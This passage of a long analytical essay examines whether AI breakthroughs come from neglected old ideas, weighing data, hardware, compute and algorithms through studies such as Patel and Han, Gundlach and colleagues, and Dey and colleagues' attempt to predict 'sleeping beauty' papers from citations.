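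Some of the dataset ages are also too low. Watson's documents count as one year old because someone had updated the collection the year before, but Wikipedia had existed for ten years by then. Google gathered its text in the same year as the translation result, which guaranteed an age of zero. The Arcade Learning Environment is hardly a dataset, since it lets a program generate its own experience by playing old Atari games.

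The algorithm ages depend even more on judgement, because five of the six systems used what Wissner-Gross calls a variant of the old method. GoogLeNet's design dated from 2014, and DeepMind published its version of Q-learning, which adds a deep convolutional network, in 2013. Counting from those dates lowers the average age from 18 years to 10.5. The average instead rises above 20 years if convolutional networks are dated from 1979 and hidden Markov models from the 1970s, when Sutton says they competed in a speech recognition contest.

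Wissner-Gross also chose the cases because they had succeeded and made news. A fair test would include big datasets that led to little and breakthroughs that used new algorithms. The largest advance since the essay reverses the pattern. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, the transformer was three years old, but Google had already used 1.8 trillion tokens of text in 2005, about six times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Wissner-Gross had wondered whether existing algorithms and hardware might soon be enough to write long compositions and pass standard exams, given the right data. Machines learned to do both within a few years, but with far more compute and the transformer, which appeared the year after the essay.

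Even if every figure in the tally were right, an old algorithm has not necessarily been neglected. Hidden Markov models were the standard method in speech recognition by 1994, and any student of reinforcement learning would have read about Q-learning in a textbook. Of the six algorithms, only convolutional networks have a substantial record of neglect, mostly in computer vision.

### Four breakthroughs, four sources of data

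Jack Morris makes a related argument about language models in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025). He counts four breakthroughs and says each was the first to use a new source of data on a large scale. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, and transformers learned from web text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) let models learn from people's ratings of their answers. Reasoning models learn from verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

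Morris says the underlying methods arguably all existed by the 1990s. Policy gradients date from 1992, and the way language models learn to predict text goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. He expects the next breakthrough to revive a long-known idea too, using data from video or robots. He thinks that if nobody had discovered the transformer, researchers might have trained LSTMs or state space models on the web instead. As evidence, he cites a project whose researchers spent about a year adjusting a state space model in hundreds of ways until it did about as well as a transformer trained on the same data.

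That project shows that two good designs can reach the same score on one dataset. It also took a year of work on algorithms, with the transformer's score as a target, so it is poor evidence that algorithms hardly matter. The LSTM is the better comparison because researchers already had it in 2017. In scaling experiments, it falls further behind the transformer as compute grows.

The four sources of data were not all new either. Web text had been plentiful for more than a decade, and there had been people to rate answers and compilers to check them for much longer. As with policy gradients, developers had lacked a model whose answers were worth rating or checking. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, calls the arrival of such models a data breakthrough, but one could just as well credit the compute and the architecture that produced them.

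Whether the ideas were old depends on how broadly one describes them. "Supervised learning", Morris's label for the first two breakthroughs, covers nearly every network since the 1950s. Described that broadly, the transformer is an old idea, although the attention mechanism it relies on dates from 2014. Someone searching old papers for the next breakthrough would need a far more specific description.

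### How much of the gain comes from data

Millidge argues more broadly that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that come from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger training set, which its developers tailored much more closely to the tasks in the tests. This was a judgement from experience, which Millidge proposed checking by training both 2022 and 2025 designs on the data from each year.

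Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a larger version of that experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text, then trained models from scratch on combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The 2019 text, about 9 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole web, which its makers filtered with a program trained to predict what text would improve a model. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

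At 10^19 training operations, the newer text brought a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7, so data accounts for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. That split is rough, because independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would combine to about 44, but Patel and Han's figure for changing both together, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only about 15 over six years.

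Patel and Han give two reasons why data might matter less in the largest models. Small models have little capacity to spare, so filtering out poor text helps them more. Also, much research on model design has aimed to keep very large training runs stable and affordable, and this benefit barely shows up in small runs. Patel and Han's largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the compute of the largest runs of 2025.

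Some of the gain from newer data may also reflect how closely the text resembled the tests. The Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because such material is little help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The experiment also doesn't settle Morris's argument, because most of the collections were different selections from the same archive of web pages, made with better filters, which are themselves algorithms.

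The recipes also offer little support for the idea that capability jumps come from long-neglected work. The changes Patel and Han list include a 2021 method for encoding word order and a simpler method, from 2019, for normalising a layer's outputs. The experiment did not cover reinforcement learning, which they say produced many of the gains of the past two years.

Better data may not explain the whole gain in efficiency. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about a million in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and it is hard to attribute that much to the differences between their designs. Better data would help explain the gain, but some studies that try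 to exclude models trained on other models' output still find very fast progress, so Ho thinks scale-dependent techniques are also important.

### Hardware and compute

Hooker's term "hardware lottery" describes an idea that wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. For example, until the mid-1990s AI students had to master LISP or Prolog, which suited logic but were clumsy for neural networks. Neural network researchers had no obvious language to use until Matlab in 1992.

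The capsule network, designed in 2017 to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks, may be a more recent loser of the hardware lottery. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so hardly anyone will build one for an unproven idea. The transformer may owe some of its success to the same lottery. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the transformer's fit with graphics chips hides how many examples it needs, though the paper is promoting a rival design.

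Sutton's explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* is that most AI researchers have worked as if computing power were fixed. On that assumption, they improve a program by building in what people know about the problem, which helps at first. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, general methods that can use more of it pull ahead. Sutton thinks search and learning scale best. Chess researchers learned this in 1997, and researchers working on the board game Go learned it twenty years later.

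On this account, a method can lose every fair comparison for decades even if researchers read the results correctly. Their mistake is to judge it only on the computers they have now. Moore's law was public knowledge, so a researcher in 1990 could have projected the growth in computing power and chosen the method that improved fastest with it. Few did, and some ideas that seem to have waited because they were impractical actually waited because researchers didn't plan for cheaper computers.

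Graphics chips were both better suited to neural networks and faster, so it is hard to tell whether the ideas had waited for a better kind of hardware or for more speed. The Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer from 1985, helps a little to separate the two explanations, although Hooker counts it among the machines built for logic programming. Danny Hillis, who founded the company that made it, told Web of Stories that people tried neural networks on it but that it was thousands of times too slow. If he is right, a better kind of hardware alone would not have been enough in the 1980s.

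Handwritten digit recognition provides the best evidence that faster computing alone could revive an old method. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reports an error of 0.35% on a test set from 1998, using ordinary backpropagation and a network without convolution. A convolutional network had reached 0.40% in 2003. Both networks were trained on distorted copies of the digits as well as the originals, so the main new element in 2010 was the graphics card.

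The test has 10,000 digits, so the new result improved on the 2003 result by only five digits. But many researchers had believed that plain deep networks did not work at all, and the new result suggests that these networks had mostly needed more training time. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, then reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several such networks.

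### Data, supporting techniques and reputation

Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024) argue in *How Small is Big Enough?* that once computing power was no longer the main obstacle to deep learning, free labelled datasets allowed researchers to develop designs that would not otherwise have existed. Their main example is CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures that graduate students labelled around a summer school in 2008, under the supervision of Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair. Researchers could use it on a personal computer, and they tested designs like AlexNet on it before moving to ImageNet.

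According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, Geoffrey Hinton gave four reasons for the delay: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong function in each unit. The last two problems came from a lack of supporting techniques, small inventions that the main idea needs to work well.

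As in a recurrent network, the error signal can fade as it passes backward, because each layer multiplies it by the slope of its activation function. The logistic function, a common choice at the time, has a slope of at most a quarter. Leaving aside the effect of the weights, the signal could shrink to less than a millionth of its original size after ten layers. An active rectified linear unit has a slope of 1, so it does not shrink the signal.

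Starting weights seem to have been less of an obstacle. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed that backpropagation could train a deep network if an earlier stage of training without labels had set good starting weights. The 2010 digit network and most later networks skipped that stage. The main contribution of the 2006 work may have been to persuade people that deep networks were worth another try.

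Persuasion mattered because neural networks had fallen out of favor. Souza and colleagues describe how the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio during this period with fellowships, meetings and summer schools. The sums were modest, which suggests that a little money can keep a neglected idea alive, although the institute also helped fund the study by Souza and colleagues. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that he was surprised by how late deep learning came.

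### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation implies a different result if researchers change one ingredient and keep the others fixed. Most of them do not by themselves mean that anyone overlooked the idea.

| Cause of delay | Evidence that would point to it | Was the idea overlooked? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable hardware | The method beats its rivals at an equal number of operations but loses at equal running time | No, until suitable chips are on sale |
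| Too little compute | The method improves with compute on every kind of chip, and overtakes its rivals only in large runs | No, though someone might have foreseen its success |
| Missing data | The old method with new data beats newer methods with old data | No, unless people could have afforded to collect the data |
| Missing supporting technique | The old method fails on modern chips and data until someone adds the technique | Only if the technique was already available |
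| Lost funding or reputation | The method works on the equipment of its own time as soon as someone tries it | Yes |

Capsule networks would be a good subject for the first of these tests. If they recognised images better than convolutional networks after the same number of operations, the chips would explain their obscurity. If they did worse, there would be no need to invoke Hooker's hardware lottery. The evidence suggests that reputation rather than hardware delayed backpropagation, because a 1960s mainframe could have run Hinton's first demonstration in minutes.

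Often several ingredients are missing at once. Hooker compares breakthroughs to the happy families in *Anna Karenina*, because both need many things to go right and a single failing is enough to spoil them. As with AlexNet, neglect can explain only the delay after the last ingredient arrived. Reasoning models needed the policy-gradient method, available since 1992, and strong base models, which came much later. If GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model good enough, the delay before OpenAI's first reasoning model was 18 months, some of which must have been spent building and training it. Wissner-Gross's method would count from 1992 and give the idea an age of 32 years.

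Ideas that waited for a missing technique are the hardest to classify, because the technique may already have been published in another field. Diffusion models could have drawn on score matching from the start, and the fast approximation that made Muon practical was decades old. In both cases someone knew each part, but researchers overlooked the combination, which a search for neglected papers one at a time would probably miss.

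## Experiments that measure what each technique contributed

The best evidence on how much each technique contributed comes from language models, because several groups have tried to divide the past decade's gains among individual techniques. In the most detailed account, most of the gain comes from the transformer, which researchers recognised as important at once.

### Compute-equivalent gain

These studies mostly measure a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the older method needs to reach the same score.

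The measured gain depends on which score the researchers choose as the target. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained 15 well-known image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI later showed that estimates made this way can vary about tenfold. If the target is easy, newer methods look only slightly better, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute. The gain can look almost unlimited if the target is so hard that old methods might never reach it.

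Nobody has measured what convolution contributed to AlexNet, but one experiment measured how much later techniques improved the digit reader of 1989. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the reader in 2022 at the same size, with a modern training method and modern protection against overfitting. These changes reduced its error rate by 60%, so a good part of what the old design could do depended on supporting techniques that came later.

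### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate for language models is by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who wrote *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results from 231 models and fitted them to a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word or word fragment. *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The other letters are constants. To account for improvements in methods, the researchers multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with the year, so that a newer model performs like an older one with more weights and text. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about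 every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They credited the transformer with a 7.2-fold gain, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, though the confidence interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7. With their method, they could not reliably measure the gains from individual techniques or separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

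*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic objection. The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If those with better methods tended to use less data, a comparison between developers would make extra data look less useful than it is. The fit would then attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Controlled experiments put β, which measures how quickly more data reduces the loss, at about 0.37, but the historical fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it might be about nine times too high.

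Because this correction divides the growth rate by nine, it reduces a total gain of 22,000-fold to about 3-fold. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is 10, and a ninth of that is 1.1, which corresponds to a factor of about 3. Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass and says the bias could go the other way, since the developers with the most data may also have the best methods. In simulations with a true growth rate of 45% a year, the fit gave rates from 16.5% to 93% as the correlation between data and skill went from 0.5 to −0.5. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

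More historical data have not settled the matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) again finds a very wide range of estimates, and it includes too few suitable models to test whether gains depend on the amount of compute. Whitfill recommends controlled experiments, in which researchers choose the method and the amount of compute.

### Removing techniques from a small transformer

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reported the most thorough experiments of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025 and since revised. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

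| Newer technique | Older technique | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block of the network | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sine-wave encoding from 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Schedule from 2017 | Under 1.05 |

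When the researchers replaced four of the newer components with older ones together, the newer set's combined gain was 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted from the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car wasn't designed for it. Ablations can therefore exaggerate what each technique contributed, and an ablation of convolution in AlexNet might do the same.

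The complete modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into fragments raised the total to about 76. This was far short of 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for techniques whose gains increase with compute.

### An advantage that grows with compute

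The experiments compared transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. Loss above an unavoidable 1.9 fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for the transformers and *C*^−0.067 for the LSTMs, where *C* is compute. To match a transformer's loss, an LSTM's compute must therefore grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's compute advantage grows as *C*^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in its compute.

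The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with harder targets and more compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gives an advantage of about 77 times. At the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, moving from an LSTM to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain.

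The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and the amount of text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would use 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published scaling laws that by 2023 the better division was worth a factor of 3.7. They assumed that developers had followed the earlier advice, but concede that for many models nobody knows whether developers did.

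The smaller improvements to the transformer added a factor of about 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues took a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts from earlier studies, and their reconstructed total came to 3,360. They put the gap between that total and 22,000 at a factor of 6.5. But their total covers the eleven years from 2012, while the 22,000 covers the period from 2014. Halving every eight months for eleven years would give a factor of about 93,000, so the gap over the same period is closer to a factor of 28.

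The total is very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train, by the 6*ND* rule, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curves by almost five orders of magnitude. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A revision of the paper had already halved the total from 6,930. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and an LSTM might do better with the same attention.

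The claim that most of the gain in this account depends on scale is much more certain, because the two scale-dependent changes remained responsible for most of it throughout those sensitivity tests. Still, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes too far in calling the evidence for this bias towards large scale conclusive, since all the models had fewer than 30 million weights. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that the relationship could change at higher compute. Ho also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent techniques cannot easily explain. Better data might explain it, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han have since filled part of that gap by finding that data contributed more than model design between 2019 and 2025.

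If scale dependence is this important, a single innovation can look like a series of new ones as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, simply because developers keep spending more on compute, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar comparison based on the earlier version of the experiments. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose by a factor of about 21,400 if compute grew as it actually did, but only 155 if compute stayed at 10^18 operations.

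### The share from neglected work

Dating each change in the reconstruction shows how much of the gain could have come from neglected work. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale, so they add up even though the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share | Date | Neglected beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% | 2017, with attention from 2014 | No |
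| Better division between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% | 2022 | No |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2 | 9% | 1991, sparse version 2017 | Hardly |
| Other changes to the transformer | 1.3 | 3% | Mostly 2019 to 2021 | No |

On these figures, at least 88% of the gain came from work that was new when developers adopted it. The better division of compute corrected advice that was only two years old. Mixture-of-experts is the only old idea in the table, and researchers had kept working on it. Even if it counts as overlooked, it accounts for about 9% of the gain.

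That share may be too low, because newer studies found much larger gains from mixture-of-experts. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain increased with compute. Replacing the factor of 2 in the reconstruction with 7 raises the method's share to 21%, and replacing it with 20 raises the share to 29%. The transformer would still have the largest share in either case.

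The transformer's share is also disputed. Ho and colleagues estimate it at a fifth, which would leave most of the gain unexplained, and some of the rest could have come from older ideas. But their figure is an average across models of many sizes, so it would understate a gain concentrated in the largest ones.

These experiments also use the LSTM as their starting point, so they can't measure what it contributed, or what backpropagation contributed before it. The transformer made the largest measured contribution, and anyone who considers it a version of Schmidhuber's fast weights could credit that contribution to neglected work, though the resemblance is only partial.

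### How a good idea can stay dormant

Scale dependence provides another explanation for why old papers go uncited, which does not require anyone to have made a mistake. As an invented illustration, suppose a new method's gain over its rival at compute *C* is

(*C*/10^18)^0.2.

At 10^16 operations, the new method's efficiency gain is 0.4, so it needs 2.5 times as much compute as the method it is compared with. The two are equally efficient at 10^18 operations, and the new method is 6.3 times as efficient at 10^22.

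How long the method stays dormant depends on how fast compute budgets grow. Going from 10^16 to 10^18 operations takes about 13 years if compute doubles every two years, but only a little over three if it doubles every six months. Meanwhile the paper would get few citations, and it could later look like a sleeping beauty. Tests at two scales could have revealed the method's promise, because it needs 6.3 times as much compute as its rival at 10^14 operations and the gap narrows considerably by 10^16.

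Something similar might have happened to the transformer if somebody had invented it much earlier. Gundlach and colleagues' curves cross at about 10^13 operations if they are extended to smaller amounts of computation, and below that the LSTM would do better. A computer performing ten million operations a second would take almost 12 days to reach that point, so a transformer might have shown no advantage on machines that slow. This calculation is rough because it extends the curves far below the range they were fitted to.

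In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a technique's benefit depends on scale. They call a technique compute-dependent if it does, and compute-independent if the technique helps about equally at every scale. They trained small language models with about 50 million and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each, adding different techniques to the same basic design.

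| Technique | Their classification | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

Both kinds of attention save memory or computation when a model handles long texts. They made the smaller model less efficient but were almost harmless in the larger one, which is how a dormant technique would behave. However, neither gain rose above 1, and two model sizes are too few to show that the trend would continue. The reported gains also conflict with the reported losses. The larger model's loss was 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.542 without it, so by the researchers' definition the gain from sparse attention should have been above 1.

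The gains from the compute-independent techniques also changed with scale, and were smaller in the larger model. The combined gain from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster way of calculating attention fell from 3.5 to 1.8. Some techniques therefore look best in small tests. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said the same of many innovations. A poor result on a small model gives little reason to expect a good one on a large model, unless tests at several sizes show the gap closing.

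Sanderson and colleagues calculate from the original 2017 results that the transformer matched or beat the best earlier translation systems with 20 to 50 times less compute. The smaller version used only about 3 × 10^18 operations, and the larger about 2 × 10^19.

Other techniques took even less compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 techniques used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute that each original paper used. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations in total, and the researchers trained every model on one machine with eight graphics chips. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 techniques with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations, because they made existing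 calculations faster without changing the results.

These figures suggest that a small group can invent a technique that later becomes important for the largest models. They probably understate the compute needed to discover one, because they leave out failed experiments and the later work that showed the technique still helped at larger scale. Barnett also found that, among techniques that needed more than negligible compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. A group with a fixed budget would find it harder each year to show that a technique whose benefit depends on scale was worth adopting.

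The same growth could also revive neglected ideas. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent technique stands out more in a larger experiment, so researchers need less judgement to recognise it. Even a badly built transformer would now easily beat an LSTM. If that is generally true, larger budgets should eventually bring back useful old ideas even if nobody searches the neglected literature, as long as somebody tries the ideas again.

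### Reasoning models

Gundlach and colleagues' account ends in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, the best-supported of the recent capability jumps. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated that an ordinary model would have needed roughly ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Ho and colleagues had estimated a similar gain, 7.2 times, for the transformer.

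The figure is highly uncertain because few pairs of models are suitable for comparison. For example, it is debatable whether Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, or differs in other ways too. Reasoning models also use much more computation for each answer, which a measure based on training compute does not include.

The tenfold gain also cannot be directly multiplied by Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360, because the tenfold gain is based on test scores and the 3,360 on predicting text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions whether efficiency is the right measure for reinforcement learning. If an ordinary model could not do a task with any realistic amount of training, the compute-equivalent gain has no useful value.

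The gain came from an old method that researchers had not neglected. Forethought expects the gain to increase with scale but finds no conclusive evidence that it does. Measuring this would be hard because reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages, and researchers would have to keep all of them comparable across models of very different sizes.

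## Prediction tests: can a neglected paper be spotted early?

Neglected work seems to have contributed little to the gains in language models, but anyone who could pick out the few old papers that will matter would still have a head start. The most direct test in computer science is discouraging. Dey and colleagues built a program to identify sleeping beauties, and 73% of the papers it flagged were correctly identified. However, half of the papers in their test were sleeping beauties. In the real literature, where sleeping beauties are rare, the program would be right about less than 8% of the papers it flagged.

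### Why citation models miss late awakenings

Researchers have long tried to predict how many citations a paper will get. According to the short history in *SciImpact* (2026), early methods used facts available around publication, such as the authors' records. Later models followed citations over time and accounted for cumulative advantage, the tendency of well-cited papers to attract more citations, and ageing, the gradual loss of interest in old papers.

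As an invented example, suppose a paper of age *t* with *c* citations gains new ones at a rate proportional to

(1 + *c*) × 2^(−*t*/5),

so that interest halves every five years. At age ten, a paper with 49 citations gains new ones 50 times as fast as a paper with none. The uncited paper's rate has fallen to a quarter of what it was at publication, and it will keep falling unless somebody happens to cite the paper. Ke and colleagues point out that all the citation models of the time gave this advantage to early starters. In such models, a paper either gathers citations early or never gathers many, so they cannot predict delayed recognition.

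Luck can still occasionally delay a paper's recognition. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who choose their references at random, and one of the simulated papers goes unnoticed for ten years before its citations rise sharply. Ke and colleagues' simulations produced only mild cases of delayed recognition, so luck probably doesn't explain the extreme ones. But if many of the mild cases are due to luck, nothing about those papers could have been used to predict their later recognition.

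The longer a paper is neglected, the less likely it is to become widely cited later. Van Raan found that the length of neglect matters less if the paper gets a few citations during that time. Neglected papers with a few citations are therefore better bets than those with none, though they are also the ones other people are most likely to have noticed.

### A program that looks for sleeping beauties

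Dey and colleagues took 2,300 sleeping beauties from 1960 to 1980 and 2,300 other randomly chosen papers from the same period. They described each paper by 14 features, such as the number of authors, how often other people had cited those authors, where the paper appeared, and how widely its citations so far were spread across computer science. They trained a support vector machine, a standard learning method, on nine-tenths of the papers and used it to classify the remaining tenth. They repeated this until they had classified every paper.

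With the features as they stood in 1980, the program flagged 1,426 papers, and 1,046 of them were sleeping beauties, so its precision was 0.73. There were 2,300 sleeping beauties in all, so its recall was 0.45.

Dey and colleagues describe this as identifying sleeping beauties immediately after publication, but many of the papers were already years old by 1980. Those from 1970 or earlier had completed the ten quiet years that define a sleeping beauty. The most informative feature was the range of fields citing the paper, which can't be measured for a new paper because nobody has cited it yet. The next most informative were how many papers the venue had published and whether it was a journal or a conference, but a new preprint often has no venue. Dey and colleagues do not give separate results for the newest papers, which would show whether sleeping beauties can be identified early.

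The program also learned from information that nobody had in 1980, because the researchers labeled the training papers using citations up to 2011. A forecaster in 1980 could have learned only from papers that had already awakened, which would have been fewer and older.

### The same program at realistic rates

Precision depends on how common sleeping beauties are among the papers the program examines. The program wrongly flagged 380 of the 2,300 ordinary papers, a false-alarm rate of 16.5%. If *p* is the base rate, the share of all papers that are sleeping beauties, then

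precision = 0.455*p* / (0.455*p* + 0.165(1 − *p*)).

Among computer science papers with at least 20 citations, 2.85% are sleeping beauties. In 100,000 such papers, the program would find about 1,296 of the 2,850 sleeping beauties. It would also wrongly flag 16.5% of the other 97,150 papers, or about 16,050. Its precision would be 1,296 out of about 17,350 flagged papers, or 7.5%.

Among machine learning papers of all kinds, 0.23% are sleeping beauties, or 230 in 100,000. The program would find about 105 of those 230 and wrongly flag about 16,480 other papers, so 0.6% of the papers it flagged would be sleeping beauties.

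Dey and colleagues repeated the test with features from later years, when the program had more citations to work with.

| Features as of | Sleeping beauties found (of 2,300) | False alarms (of 2,300) | Precision in the test | Precision at 2.85% | Precision at 0.23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1,046 | 380 | 73% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 1990 | 1,238 | 401 | 76% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| 1995 | 1,502 | 387 | 80% | 10.2% | 0.9% |

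Fifteen more years of citations helped the program find many more sleeping beauties but did not reduce false alarms, so precision at realistic rates of sleeping beauties hardly improved. By 1990, even the newest papers had finished their ten quiet years, so the later results are closer to recognising sleeping beauties than to predicting them.

These percentages are approximate. Nobody can tell in advance which papers will reach 20 citations, so using the 2.85% rate requires some knowledge of the future. The rate is probably too low for older papers. Dey and colleagues also don't say whether their 2,300 ordinary papers all had at least 20 citations. If they did, the false-alarm rate could be quite different for the many papers that are rarely cited.

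A paper the program flags is still about 2.7 times as likely to be a sleeping beauty as one picked at random, which would help someone already planning to read a sample of old papers. But for half the machine learning papers it flags to be sleeping beauties, with the same recall, the program would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, roughly 1/160 of its actual rate.

### The amount of reading

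With a false-alarm rate of 16.5%, the program would create a lot of reading. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers across all its subjects in October 2026. The program would wrongly flag about 7,000 of them. At 15 minutes each, checking those would take about 1,740 hours, or a month's work for eleven people. At machine learning's base rate, the month's papers would include about 97 future sleeping beauties, and the program would miss 53 of them.

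The number of papers is also growing faster. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's monthly totals as 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The total about doubled in eight years and then again in two, partly because AI tools make papers quicker to produce. False alarms increase in proportion to submissions, even if the number of valuable papers doesn't. If submissions doubled and the number of future sleeping beauties stayed the same, the program's already low precision would roughly halve.

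Patent citations might be a more selective signal. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) compares papers in *Science* and *Nature* that scientists recognised late with papers they recognised at once. The papers recognised late had a stronger and longer-lasting influence on patents. But the comparison leaves out papers that nobody ever recognised, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

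In van Raan's data, sleeping beauties in engineering and computer science were about seven times as likely as papers in general to be cited in patents. A patent citation would therefore raise a neglected paper's estimated chance of recovery from roughly one in 3,150 to about one in 430, but the first such citation usually comes too late to be an early warning.

### Forecasting topics instead of papers

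It may be easier to predict that a subject will grow than which neglected paper will gain attention. Mario Krenn and colleagues (2023) built a network of more than 64,000 concepts from about 143,000 AI papers, linking two concepts when they appeared together in a paper. They compared ten methods of predicting which unlinked concepts researchers would connect next. The best methods relied on carefully chosen statistics about the network rather than learning from the raw network.

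Xuemei Gu and Krenn extended this to a network built from more than 21 million papers and tried to predict which new combinations would become highly cited. In most of their experiments, when given one combination that became highly cited and one that did not, their program ranked the highly cited one higher more than nine times in ten (an area under the curve above 0.9).

That measure does not depend on how rare success is, so like Dey and colleagues' 73%, it can make predictions look better than they are. Even the smaller network has about two billion possible pairs of concepts, so a program that ranks nine in ten correctly could still fill the top of its list with mistakes. A new link between two concepts also doesn't mean either was neglected.

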